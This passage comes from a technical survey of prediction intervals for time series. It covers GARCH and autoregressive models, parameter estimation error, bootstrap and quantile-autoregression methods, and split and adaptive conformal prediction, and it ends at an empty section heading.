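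To measure the benefit, they simulated a GARCH(1,1) series with a long-run variance of 1, $\alpha=0.088$ and $\beta=0.902$. They used the true parameters to forecast low quantiles of the total return over several horizons, once from the long-run distribution and once from the distribution given past returns. In their setup, the expected loss of a correct forecast is the expected shortfall, the average amount lost when the return falls below the quantile. Because returns in this model are symmetric around zero, the percentage reductions in expected loss they found also apply to the interval scores of the corresponding central intervals.

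| Length of the period forecast | 98% interval | 90% interval | 60% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 2 days | 21% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 days | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| 66 days | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Knowing recent volatility matters most for intervals with high coverage, whose limits lie in the tails. For the 60% interval, the gains are small even one day ahead, and for the 66-day return (about three months of trading) they are too small to distinguish from zero with 100,000 simulated forecasts.

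### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose a related principle, which is to maximise *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecast distribution, subject to *calibration*, the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Shorter intervals are therefore preferred only among calibrated forecasts. In their simulation, the average width of a 90% interval was 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's and 4.65 for the climatological forecaster, who used the long-run distribution. All three had close to 90% coverage, so coverage alone could not distinguish them, but width could.

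The result depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Gneiting and colleagues construct a forecaster who passes the histogram check and is sharper than the ideal forecaster. If the true standard deviation alternates between 4 and 1, for example, their construction can produce forecasts with standard deviations of 3.16 and 1.58 whose histogram is flat over the two dates. The average forecast variance is 6.25, below the true average of 8.5. The forecasts are too narrow on volatile dates and too wide on calm ones, as are the intervals from the rule with the shortest average length.

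They also prove that if a forecaster issues the same distribution every time and it passes the histogram check, its variance can't be below the average true variance. The rare-state example is consistent with this result. Its long-run variance is 301, exactly the average of the conditional variances. The central 95% of the distribution still lies within ±2.30, and almost all the variance comes from outcomes outside that interval.

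Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, say the common prescription is to choose the shortest interval when all the candidates meet Christoffersen's conditions. In their usual form, these conditions require the right frequency of misses and no dependence between misses on different dates. If the states in the two-state series are independent from date to date, the rule with the shortest average length meets both conditions. A forecaster following the prescription would then choose that rule over the conditional interval, although it misses 7.9% of volatile outcomes and 2.1% of calm ones.

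Requiring 95% coverage in each state excludes that rule, so the forecaster has to minimise length separately on every date. Kabaila and Syuhada note that if the density is continuous with a single peak, the shortest interval with a given conditional coverage has equal density at its two limits. For a normal distribution, this is the usual interval centred on the conditional mean.

For a skewed distribution, the shortest interval differs from the one between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Suppose the logarithm of the next value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The percentile interval runs from 0.38 to 2.66. The shortest 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 2.32 and is 10% narrower, but 4.6% of outcomes lie above it and only 0.4% below. The interval score favours the percentile interval because its penalties are set for equal miss rates in the two tails. The shorter interval may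 be a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about total coverage, but probably not for someone for whom high values are dangerous.

Even when intervals are calibrated, their average width can hide large differences between them. The conditional intervals in the rare-state series have an average half-width of 7.78, but no individual half-width is close to that value. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the distribution of widths when volatility changes.

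## Allowing for estimated parameters

Forecasters usually estimate a model's parameters from the series they want to forecast. A *plug-in interval* puts these estimates into the known-parameter formula as if they were exact. It allows for the next innovation but not for errors in the estimates, so its coverage is usually below 95%. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but it also depends on the series' recent values. In an AR(1), it is largest when the last value is far from the mean.

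### The extra variance in an AR(1)

Suppose a forecaster estimates the coefficient of a mean-zero AR(1) by least squares from $n$ observations and obtains $\hat\phi$. The error of the one-step forecast is

$$Y_{T+1}-\hat\phi\,y_T=\varepsilon_{T+1}+(\phi-\hat\phi)\,y_T .$$

In large samples $\hat\phi$ has a variance of about $(1-\phi^2)/n$. The next innovation is independent of the sample, so the two variances add:

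$$\text{error variance}\approx\sigma^2+\frac{y_T^2\,(1-\phi^2)}{n}.$$

The last value multiplies the error in the coefficient, so the extra variance grows with the square of the last value. With $\phi=0.8$, $\sigma=1$, 50 observations and a last value of 4, it is $16\times0.36/50=0.115$. The half-width should then rise from 1.96 to 2.07, or by 5.6%. A forecaster who keeps to 1.96 gets coverage of about 93.7%. After a last value of 0, an error in the coefficient has no effect on the forecast, and the half-width stays at 1.96. (If the forecaster also estimates the mean, that adds roughly another $\sigma^2/n$ whatever the last value is.)

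At longer horizons the forecast uses $\hat\phi^h$, whose error is about $h\phi^{h-1}$ times the error in $\hat\phi$. If the last value is 4, the interval should be roughly 9% wider than the plug-in interval at two steps, 10% wider at four and 4% wider at ten. The extra width grows at first because errors in the coefficient compound, then shrinks because the forecast returns to the mean whatever the coefficient is.

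Errors in $\hat\sigma$ affect coverage whatever the last observed value is. With 50 observations, the interval $\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma$ has coverage of about 94.4% even if $\phi$ is known. Replacing 1.96 with 2.01, from Student's t distribution, raises the coverage to 95%.

The unconditional interval also requires an estimate of the long-run standard deviation, and autocorrelation makes that estimate imprecise. When $\phi=0.8$, 50 observations give about as much information about the long-run variance as 11 independent ones. For a date far in the future, the estimated unconditional interval therefore has coverage of about 92.5%, even if the mean is known.

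### One sample, both fixed and random

The variance formula treats $y_T$ as fixed and $\hat\phi$ as random, even though $\hat\phi$ is estimated from data that include $y_T$. Beutner and colleagues regard this as an open question for time-series forecasting in general. The forecaster has to hold the sample fixed, because recent observations help predict the future, but can measure estimation error only by considering how the estimate would vary across other samples.

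The conflict is more serious in some models than in others. An AR(1) forecast conditions only on the last value. The rest of the sample can still vary, so $\hat\phi$ still has a distribution, although not quite the usual one. In a GARCH model, the next variance depends on the whole sample. Fixing the whole sample also fixes the estimates, which leaves no distribution from which to measure their error.

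For the AR(1) with normal innovations, Phillips (1979) worked out how the least-squares estimate depends on the last observed value and derived an approximation to the distribution of the forecast error given that value. *The Joint Distribution of Forecast Errors in the AR(1) Model* (Kemp, 1991) generalised the approximation to several forecast errors at once.

Many other authors avoided the problem by assuming that the forecaster has two independent series with the same parameters, one for estimating and one for forecasting. Beutner and colleagues trace this assumption back at least to Akaike in 1969. Phillips called it "quite unrealistic in practical situations", and forecasters who rely on it generally use their only series for both purposes.

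Beutner and colleagues justify the usual intervals without a second series by splitting the sample. With 1,000 observations, for example, a forecaster could estimate the parameters from the first 900, leave out the next 50 and hold only the last 50 fixed. In an AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$, the correlation across the gap is about 0.00001, so the last 50 values contain almost no information about the error in the estimates. The forecaster can therefore treat the estimates as random while holding those values fixed.

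The proof lets the gap and the final block grow with the sample, but more slowly, so that the loss of precision disappears. It then shows that the split-sample interval and the usual full-sample interval have the same centre and length in the limit, even after scaling up the length to offset its shrinkage. The estimation error in the forecast has no single limiting distribution because it depends on the last value, which keeps changing. Beutner and colleagues therefore prove that the difference between two changing distributions vanishes, a property called *merging*.

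Their main results are for confidence intervals around conditional means and variances. In the example with a last value of 4, the 95% confidence interval for the expected next value is about $3.2\pm0.67$ if the estimate equals 0.8. They also explain how to extend the argument to prediction intervals, which combine this uncertainty with that of the innovation.

The argument doesn't show how accurate the intervals are in small samples or give a rule for where to split a real sample. Phillips considered omitting the last few observations from the estimation and found a trade-off between independence and precision, with no clear best number to omit. The proof also requires dependence to fade across the gap, which excludes random walks. Beutner and colleagues advise caution with standard intervals for such persistent series.

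A Bayesian forecaster avoids the conflict by holding the data fixed and treating the parameters as random. Pesaran's econometrics textbook does this only when forecasting, after treating the parameters as fixed during estimation. Beutner and colleagues consider that combination incoherent.

### How the last value biases the estimate

For an AR(1) with normal innovations, Kabaila and Syuhada give the average error of the least-squares estimate among samples that end at a particular value:

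$$E[\hat\phi-\phi\mid Y_T=y]\approx\frac{\phi}{n}\left(\frac{y^2(1-\phi^2)}{\sigma^2}-3\right).$$

With $\phi=0.8$, $\sigma=1$ and 50 observations, the bias is about +0.044 after a last value of 4 and −0.048 after a last value of 0. The ratio inside the bracket is the squared last value divided by the long-run variance, so it averages 1. The average bias is therefore $-2\phi/n$, or −0.032 in this example. The bias changes sign when the last value is about 1.7 long-run standard deviations from the mean.

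The bias is positive after an extreme value because a series usually reaches such a value through innovations that push it further in the direction it has already moved. In a short sample, a run of these innovations makes the series look more persistent than it is.

A small change in the estimator can remove this dependence on the last value. Least squares divides the sum of products of neighbouring values by the sum of squares of all the values except the last. Kabaila and Syuhada also consider an estimator that leaves out the first square instead, and its bias is $-2\phi/n$ whatever the last value is. When the last value is 4, this estimator includes a square of 16 where least squares typically includes one of 2.78. The sum of squares is typically about 139, so the change lowers the estimate by about 0.076, which moves the bias from +0.044 to −0.032.

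The bias reduces misses at one end of the interval and adds about as many at the other. When the last value is 4, the centre is on average $4\times0.044=0.18$ too high. With $\sigma$ known, roughly 2% of outcomes lie above the plug-in interval and 4% below it. Because the two changes nearly cancel, total coverage is low mainly because of the variance of $\hat\phi$. They do not cancel for a forecaster who needs only an upper or a lower limit.

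### Correcting the coverage

Let $C(\hat\theta)$ be the coverage, given the last values, of a plug-in interval that uses the estimate $\hat\theta$ when the true parameter is $\theta$. If the estimate is exact, $C(\theta)=0.95$. For a small error,

$$C(\hat\theta)\approx0.95+C'(\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta)+\tfrac12C''(\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta)^2 .$$

The error in the estimate is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, but positive and negative errors largely cancel, so the average error (the bias) is of order $1/n$. The average squared error is also of order $1/n$. The plug-in interval's average coverage after a given history therefore differs from 95% by an amount of order $1/n$.

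A forecaster who knew this shortfall could divide it by the forecast density at the limits to find how much length to add to the interval. After a last value of 4, the shortfall is 0.0132 and the density is 0.058, so the interval needs to be about 0.23 longer, or 0.11 on each side. The half-width is then 2.07, the same as the variance formula gives.

In practice the forecaster has to calculate the shortfall from estimated parameters. The shortfall is of order $1/n$, and the estimates introduce a relative error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the corrected interval still has an error of order $n^{-3/2}$. Quadrupling the sample cuts the plug-in interval's error to about a quarter and the corrected interval's error to about an eighth.

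For all but the simplest models, the algebra for the shortfall is very long. Kabaila and Syuhada avoid it by estimating the shortfall through simulation from the fitted model. They also show that, to this order, the average of the corrected limits given the last values does not depend on the estimator's conditional bias. A forecaster can therefore use whichever efficient estimator is most convenient, even though the estimators have very different biases. Beutner and colleagues point out that corrections of this kind usually need a specified innovation distribution and a model with a finite number of lags, which excludes GARCH.

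A forecaster could instead correct only the average coverage, for example by widening the interval by the same percentage on every date. In the AR(1) example, the average extra variance is 2% of the innovation variance, so this adjustment gives a half-width of 1.98. Coverage is then about 93.9% when the last value is 4 and 95.2% when it is 0. Adjusting for the last value gives half-widths of 2.07 and 1.96, and coverage close to 95% in both cases.

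Kabaila and He compared these two aims using their own measure, the average squared difference between an interval's coverage given all of the data and 95%. For one-step forecasts of a mean-zero AR(1) with normal innovations, adjusting for coverage given the last observation was better. They illustrated the measure with only this case, so the ranking may not hold for other models or horizons.

### Bootstrap intervals

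A *bootstrap* measures estimation error by creating many artificial samples and re-estimating the parameters on each. It can also draw future innovations from the model's residuals, so the forecaster does not have to assume they are normally distributed. The main bootstrap methods for autoregressions differ in what they hold fixed when creating the samples.

Thombs and Schucany proposed a method in 1990 that holds the last $p$ values of an AR(p) fixed throughout:

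1. Fit the model to the observed series, both forwards and backwards in time, and keep both sets of residuals.
2. Start from the observed last $p$ values and build an artificial series backwards, adding a randomly drawn backward residual at each step.
3. Estimate the coefficients again on the artificial series.
4. Return to the observed last $p$ values and run the model forwards with the new coefficients, adding a randomly drawn forward residual at each step up to the horizon.
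5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated future values.

Every artificial series ends with the values that the forecaster observed. The coefficients estimated from these series therefore reflect how estimates vary given that ending, as well as the bias that depends on the last value. McCullough (1994) warns in *Bootstrapping forecast intervals* that backward residuals are usually not independent and identically distributed. McCullough used a method that makes them so and found that it changed the intervals. Breidt, Davis and Dunsmuir (1995), in *Improved Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressions*, developed an exact way to simulate series with given last values.

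Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, do without the backward model. They build each artificial series forwards from arbitrary starting values, without constraining its final values, and estimate the coefficients on it. They then simulate the future from the last $p$ observed values using the new coefficients. The last values are thus random during estimation and fixed during forecasting, as in the usual variance formula. This method does not capture the link between the last value and the bias, but it also works for models with no convenient backward form, such as GARCH.

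Pan and Politis (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*, simulate forecast errors instead of future values. They call such an error a *predictive root*. The forward version works as follows:

1. For each date, fit the model without that date's observation and record how far the observation is from its prediction. These *predictive residuals* are slightly larger than ordinary residuals, because the fit has not adapted to the observation.
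2. Build an artificial series forwards and estimate the coefficients on it.
3. From the observed last values, simulate a future value with the original estimates, which stand in for the truth, and calculate a forecast with the new estimates. The difference is one predictive root.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the roots to the actual forecast.

Predictive roots also correct for the bias of the estimate, on average. Suppose an estimate is 0.03 too low and new estimates from the artificial series are on average another 0.03 lower. Simulating future values with those new estimates doubles the bias in the centre of the interval. Predictive roots measure the second error and move the centre back by that amount. After an extreme last value, the estimate tends to be too high instead, and only artificial series that end at that value reproduce this.

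Pan and Politis also set a stricter standard for these intervals. Estimation error vanishes as the sample grows, so an interval that leaves it out can still have the right coverage in the limit. They call an interval *pertinent* if the bootstrap also reproduces the distribution of the estimation error and keeps that error independent of the future innovation.

In 2025, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero introduced quantile-based methods that need no artificial series. The methods fit an autoregression by minimising the sum of absolute errors, which makes the estimates less sensitive to extreme innovations than least-squares estimates. To imitate estimation error, they give each observation a random positive weight with mean 1 and variance 1, refit the model and repeat with new weights. The rest of the procedure can use either simulated future values or predictive roots. With 500 observations and 1,000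 repetitions, the version with simulated values took 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the method of Pascual and colleagues and 5.6 for that of Pan and Politis.

### Simulated coverage and length

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero tested all these methods on 500 simulated series from an AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.6 and normal innovations. For each series, they drew 1,000 possible future values and counted how many fell inside each 95% interval. The table gives average coverage, with average length in brackets.

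| Method | 25 observations, 1 step | 25 observations, 3 steps | 50 observations, 1 step | 50 observations, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, normal | 91.3% (3.72) | 89.0% (4.35) | 93.3% (3.81) | 92.1% (4.55) |
| Thombs and Schucany | 91.9% (3.95) | 89.7% (4.51) | 93.4% (3.94) | 92.3% (4.62) |
| Pascual and colleagues | 91.9% (3.98) | 90.1% (4.57) | 93.5% (3.96) | 92.5% (4.65) |
| Pan and Politis | 93.8% (4.29) | 92.0% (5.03) | 94.3% (4.10) | 93.5% (4.88) |
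| Random weights, simulated values | 93.2% (4.18) | 93.2% (5.52) | 93.9% (4.03) | 94.1% (5.08) |
| Random weights, predictive roots | 93.6% (4.40) | 93.4% (5.63) | 94.3% (4.13) | 94.2% (5.10) |
| True parameters | 95% (3.92) | 95% (4.78) | 95% (3.92) | 95% (4.78) |

None of the methods reached 95% coverage on average, although the best came within a percentage point with 50 observations. Thombs and Schucany's method gave almost the same results as that of Pascual and colleagues, so holding the last value fixed during re-estimation made little difference here. One likely reason is that bias in the coefficient barely changes the total coverage of a two-sided interval. The methods with the best coverage also gave the longest intervals. With 25 observations and forecasts three steps ahead, the random-weight intervals were 15% to 18% longer than the interval a forecaster would use if the parameters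 were known.

Coverage errors are larger in individual samples than on average. With 25 observations, the one-step plug-in interval's coverage, given the observed series, differed from 95% by a root mean square of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for Pan and Politis's method. With 50 observations, the figures were 3.6 and 3.3. A correction can widen the interval to allow for estimation error in general, but the forecaster doesn't know the direction or size of the error in a particular estimate.

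The shape of the innovation distribution also matters. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero repeated the test with innovations skewed towards high values. With 50 observations, the one-step plug-in interval contained 94.3% of outcomes, but 5.5% lay above it and only 0.2% below. Pascual and colleagues' method had almost the same coverage, with 3.2% above and 2.4% below.

Accurate coverage is harder to achieve when the series is more persistent. Pascual and colleagues simulated the AR(2) series $Y_t=1.75\,Y_{t-1}-0.76\,Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, in which one component of a shock fades by only 5% a step, and made 80% intervals for three steps ahead. With 25 observations and normal innovations, coverage was 70.0% for the plug-in interval, 70.1% for Thombs and Schucany's method and 73.3% for Pascual and colleagues' method. With 100 observations, coverage was close to 78% for all three.

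Bias is a particular problem when the coefficient is close to 1. If $\phi=0.95$ and there are 50 observations, the average estimate is about 0.91. That estimate implies a long-run standard deviation that is 24% too small, so intervals for distant dates are much too narrow. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series* (Clements and Kim, 2007) compares three ways of countering the bias in such series.

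Novo and Sánchez-Sellero found the same tendency using half-yearly US unemployment rates from 1948 to 2025. They fitted an AR(2) to 50 observations at a time and made about 100 forecasts at each horizon. Four steps ahead, the 95% plug-in interval contained 82% of outcomes, compared with 92% for the random-weight method with simulated values. The average interval length rose from 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points of unemployment.

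### The GARCH case

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2006), in *Bootstrap prediction for returns and volatilities in GARCH models*, extend the forward bootstrap to GARCH(1,1). They simulate return series from the fitted model and re-estimate the parameters on each. To forecast, they run the variance equation through the observed returns with each new set of parameters. Each simulated future is therefore based on the observed returns but starts from a slightly different estimate of the current variance.

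They tested the method on 1,000 simulated series with normal innovations, $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.85$. They compared it with a bootstrap that draws new innovations but keeps the original parameter estimates. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the next return and for the variance two steps ahead.

| Observations | Next return, estimates kept fixed | Next return, estimation error included | Variance, estimates kept fixed | Variance, estimation error included |
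|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| 3,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 77.5% | 94.4% |

Including estimation error made no visible difference for returns. With 300 observations, the estimated next-step variance is typically wrong by around 17%. If it is 17% too low, the return interval has 92.6% coverage, and if it is 17% too high, 96.6%. The average is still 94.6%, but, as in the autoregression, coverage varies somewhat between samples.

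Estimation error can account for most of the uncertainty in an interval for the variance itself. If the parameters are known, the next-step variance is known exactly, so all uncertainty about it comes from estimating them. The variance two steps ahead depends on only one future innovation and cannot fall below $\omega+\beta\sigma_{T+1}^2$. If the next-step variance is 1, this minimum is 0.90, and there is a 50% chance that the variance two steps ahead lies between 0.90 and 0.95. A small error in the estimated minimum can therefore leave a large share of the possible values outside the interval.

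The results for returns also depend on whether the innovation distribution is symmetric. With innovations from a skewed exponential distribution and a sample of 300 observations, 99% intervals for the next return covered it 97.6% of the time when the estimates were kept fixed and 99.0% when estimation error was included. With 3,000 observations, coverage was 98.5% and 99.2%, respectively.

For the Madrid stock index, Pascual and colleagues compared their one-step variance intervals with variances measured from one-minute returns in March 2000. Coverage was well below the stated level. They suggest that the GARCH model may be the cause, because in that model parameter error is the only source of uncertainty about the next day's variance.

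### When the model is the larger problem

Parameter corrections assume that the model has the right form. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero also examined weekly US petrol prices from 1990 to 2004, using 600 observations for each forecast. An autoregression with four lags has few coefficients, so 600 observations should leave little estimation error. Yet 95% intervals from all the methods for ordinary autoregressions, bootstrap or not, contained only 79% to 88% of the next week's prices.

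Earlier work had found that large upward shocks to petrol prices last longer than downward ones. An ordinary autoregression applies the same coefficients to both. In a *quantile autoregression*, the coefficients can vary with the size and direction of the shock:

$$Y_t=\phi_0(U_t)+\phi_1(U_t)\,Y_{t-1}+\cdots+\phi_p(U_t)\,Y_{t-p},$$

where $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that determines which quantile of the conditional distribution occurs. To simulate the next value, the forecaster draws $U$, estimates the coefficients for that quantile and applies them to the last $p$ values. Fitting these coefficients with random weights, as before, allows for estimation error. The last values can now change the interval's width as well as its centre.

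For the petrol prices, one-step intervals from the quantile autoregression contained 97% of outcomes, whether or not they allowed for estimation error. Their average length was 9 or 10 cents a gallon, compared with 6 to 8 cents for the ordinary autoregressions.

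## Building intervals without a full model of the series

A forecaster can build a prediction interval from a method's past errors without knowing the distribution of the innovations. The simplest procedure is to collect the errors from past dates, find their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and add each percentile to the new forecast. Some official forecasters use this procedure for their published bands.

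In the temperature example, when the forecast is 0.8 times today's departure, the percentiles of its errors in a long record are close to −5.9 and 5.9, so this procedure gives the conditional interval. If the forecaster always predicts the seasonal average instead, the errors are the departures themselves, and the same procedure gives the unconditional interval.

Error percentiles around an autoregressive forecast therefore give an interval with a conditional centre and an unconditional width. Such an interval is adequate when the innovations have constant variance. If they follow a GARCH model, the interval is too wide on calm dates and too narrow on turbulent ones, like the fixed band in the earlier example.

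The forecast errors should come from dates not used to fit the model, as with Pan and Politis's predictive residuals. For a longer horizon, the forecaster uses errors at that horizon instead of a variance formula. A poor forecasting method makes the interval wide, but its average coverage can still be correct.

### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* turns this procedure into one with an exact guarantee under certain conditions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps:

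1. Divide the past data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit any forecasting method to the training part.
3. Forecast each value in the calibration part and record the absolute error.
4. Sort the $n$ calibration errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $0.95\,(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
5. Give the new forecast plus or minus $q$ as the interval.

Suppose the weather station has 19 calibration errors, in degrees: 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.7, 4.0, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3 and 6.4. For a 95% interval, the required rank is $0.95\times20=19$, so $q$ is the largest error, 6.4. If the forecast for tomorrow is 8, the interval runs from 1.6 to 14.4. An 80% interval would use the 16th error, 4.4, and run from 3.6 to 12.4.

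The guarantee requires the 19 calibration errors and the new error to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval misses only if the new error is the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 calibration errors, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and the only interval with the 95% guarantee is infinitely long.

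This 95% is an average over calibration samples as well as over future values. With 19 independent errors, one calibration sample in ten gives an interval with coverage below 89%. With 999 errors, coverage typically varies between samples by 0.7 percentage points. The guarantee also does not apply to coverage after a particular history.

Time series generally violate exchangeability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who calibrates during a long mild spell and then forecasts just after a sudden heat spike. The calibration errors are all small, but the next error is likely to be large. Volatility clustering causes the same problem, and so does a permanent change in the series, such as a website's traffic tripling after a viral video.

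Some forecasts leave no dependence in their errors. If a series is an AR(1) and the forecaster knows its coefficient, the errors are the independent innovations, which are exchangeable even though the values of the series are not. The split conformal interval then has 95% coverage, averaged over calibration samples, whatever the last observed value is.

### Why dependence often does little harm to average coverage

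In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) ask why split conformal intervals often have nearly the right coverage on time series. In their motivating experiment, each forecast error is the sum of the latest $k+1$ independent normal shocks, so errors up to $k$ dates apart share shocks and are correlated. They built 90% intervals from $n$ past errors and averaged the coverage over a million trials for each setting. Coverage was 90% when $k=0$ and lower otherwise, by an amount that looked proportional to $k/n$.

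They explain this with a measure they call the *switch coefficient*. Take the sequence of errors and cut out $g$ consecutive values, leaving an earlier piece and a later piece. Then build a second sequence with pieces of the same lengths, but put a stretch from the end of the original sequence first and a stretch from its beginning second. The switch coefficient is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two arrangements give to any event. It is small if errors more than $g$ dates apart are nearly independent. Writing $\bar\Psi_g$ for its average over all the places to cut, Barber and Pananjady prove that

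$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_g\left[\frac{g}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_g\right].$$

In the experiment, a gap of $g=k$ makes the two pieces independent, so the switch coefficient is zero and the loss is at most $k/(n+1)$. With $k=5$ and 200 calibration errors, a 90% interval has at least 87.5% coverage. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues was of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 16 percentage points here, ignoring constant factors. Barber and Pananjady also construct series whose loss is at least about a fifth of their bound for general dependent series, so that bound can be tightened by at most a factor of about five.

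The bound above applies to forecasts without memory, which use only current outside information, such as today's air pressure. An autoregression has memory because it uses the last $L$ values of the series. Its neighbouring errors depend on some of the same observations, so they may not be exchangeable even if the data are. Barber and Pananjady's bound in terms of the dependence in the data therefore allows a further loss of coverage of roughly $L/n$, or about 1 percentage point for an AR(2) with 200 observations. But memory can help, since a good autoregression removes much of the dependence from the errors. A similar bound holds when the forecaster fits the model to the earlier part of the same series, with an allowance for the first few calibration errors, which may depend on the training data.

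These results concern average coverage. In the experiment with $k=5$, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 5/6. After an error two standard deviations above zero, the next error averages 1.67 standard deviations above zero, just beyond the 90% interval's upper limit of 1.645. Coverage after such an error is therefore only 48%, even with a very long calibration sample.

### What no method can guarantee

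Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage after every history and for every data distribution with a finite sample. Barber and colleagues restate the result for independent pairs $(X,Y)$, where the forecaster knows $X$ and wants an interval for $Y$. If a method has at least 95% coverage given almost every value of $X$, for every distribution, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous $X$. Independent pairs are a special case of a time series with a predictor, so a guarantee that also holds for dependent data is at least as hard to achieve.

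A finite sample almost never contains the exact value of $X$ that the forecaster faces. Suppose a narrow range of temperatures occurs on one day in 10,000. A sample of 100 independent days has a 99% chance of containing no day in that range. The outcomes that follow such days could be completely different from all the others, and a sample without those days would look the same. An interval that must allow for every such possibility has to be infinitely long. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* describes similar impossibility results for estimating the conditional mean or median.

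A forecaster can avoid the problem by making stronger assumptions. The intervals from autoregressive and GARCH models have conditional coverage because the model specifies what happens after every history, including histories not in the sample. A weaker assumption, smoothness, is that outcomes after a departure of 9.9 or 10.1 degrees resemble those after 10. The forecaster can then learn from similar days, and conditional coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows.

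Another option is to require a weaker guarantee. Barber and colleagues first consider 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. An ordinary 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all of its misses fell in one such group, the miss rate there would be at most $0.005/0.10=5\%$. For a normal outcome, however, that interval is 43% longer than a 95% one. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee for every distribution can do essentially better than the 99.5% interval in expected length.

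Choosing a few groups in advance is more practical. For example, a forecaster might calibrate separately on calm and volatile dates, using at least 19 errors from each. If the errors within each group are exchangeable, coverage is at least 95% in both groups. Coverage can still vary within a group, such as between moderately and extremely volatile dates.

### Making the width respond to the recent past

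The simplest change is to divide each calibration error by the volatility forecast for its date, find the required quantile $q$ of these scaled errors, and multiply $q$ by the new volatility forecast. For a GARCH series with normal innovations, $q$ is close to 1.96, so the result is close to the conditional interval from the full model. McNeil and Frey's method for daily losses works in a similar way.

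Scaling is meant to give the right coverage conditional on the history. It does so if the volatility model is right, because the scaled errors are then independent draws from one distribution, which the forecaster doesn't need to know. A volatility forecast that is always twice the true volatility leaves the intervals unchanged, because it halves $q$. But if the forecast reacts too slowly to large moves, coverage is approximately right only on average.

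Quantile regression estimates the limits directly as functions of recent values or errors, without first estimating volatility. One such method, sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), predicts the distribution of the next error with a *quantile random forest*, a collection of decision trees that estimates percentiles. Quantile regression also targets coverage given the predictors, but it needs enough data to learn how the percentiles vary with them. A forecaster can correct the fitted limits by measuring how far outcomes in a separate calibration sample fall outside them, but in general this correction secures only average coverage.

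A third approach keeps the past errors but gives them unequal weights. Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, compare the latest run of errors with every earlier run of the same length. They give more weight to the errors that followed similar runs, then take percentiles of the weighted errors. After several large errors, the interval therefore depends mainly on the errors that followed earlier runs of large errors.

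Because the errors keep their signs, this method can move the interval as well as widen it. If positive errors tend to follow positive errors, both limits rise after a positive error, much as with Gonçalves and Ng's correction. Lee and colleagues target coverage given the predictors and prove that their method achieves it asymptotically, provided that dependence between errors fades quickly enough. They choose the pair of percentiles that gives the shortest interval, so the two tails may have different miss rates.

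Weights can depend on age instead of similarity. If the weight falls by 1% per date, an error from 69 dates ago counts half as much as the latest one. Weighting by age helps when the series changes gradually, but it targets average coverage. A heatwave may resemble one from two years ago more than it resembles last week's weather, yet errors from the earlier heatwave would get almost no weight.

*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, changes the stated level of the interval after each outcome. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used at date $t$, then

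$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the rate from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 5.05%. It takes 19 hits to undo the effect of one miss.

Adding up the updates over $N$ dates gives

$$\text{observed miss rate}-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{N+1}}{N\gamma}.$$

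The rate $\alpha_t$ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the interval is infinitely long and cannot miss, so the rate rises. At 1 or above, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The difference between the observed and target miss rates therefore shrinks to zero for any series. In this example, the difference is guaranteed to be at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 dates and about 1 point after 10,000.

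ACI guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses. A forecaster could meet a 5% target by giving an infinite interval on 95% of dates and an empty one on the rest. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Bellman Conformal Inference* that infinite intervals are common with ACI. Their alternative also takes into account the lengths of the intervals for the next few dates when setting the level. It produced substantially shorter intervals than ACI when the original forecast intervals were poorly calibrated, but it too guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses.

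### A comparison with and without a shift

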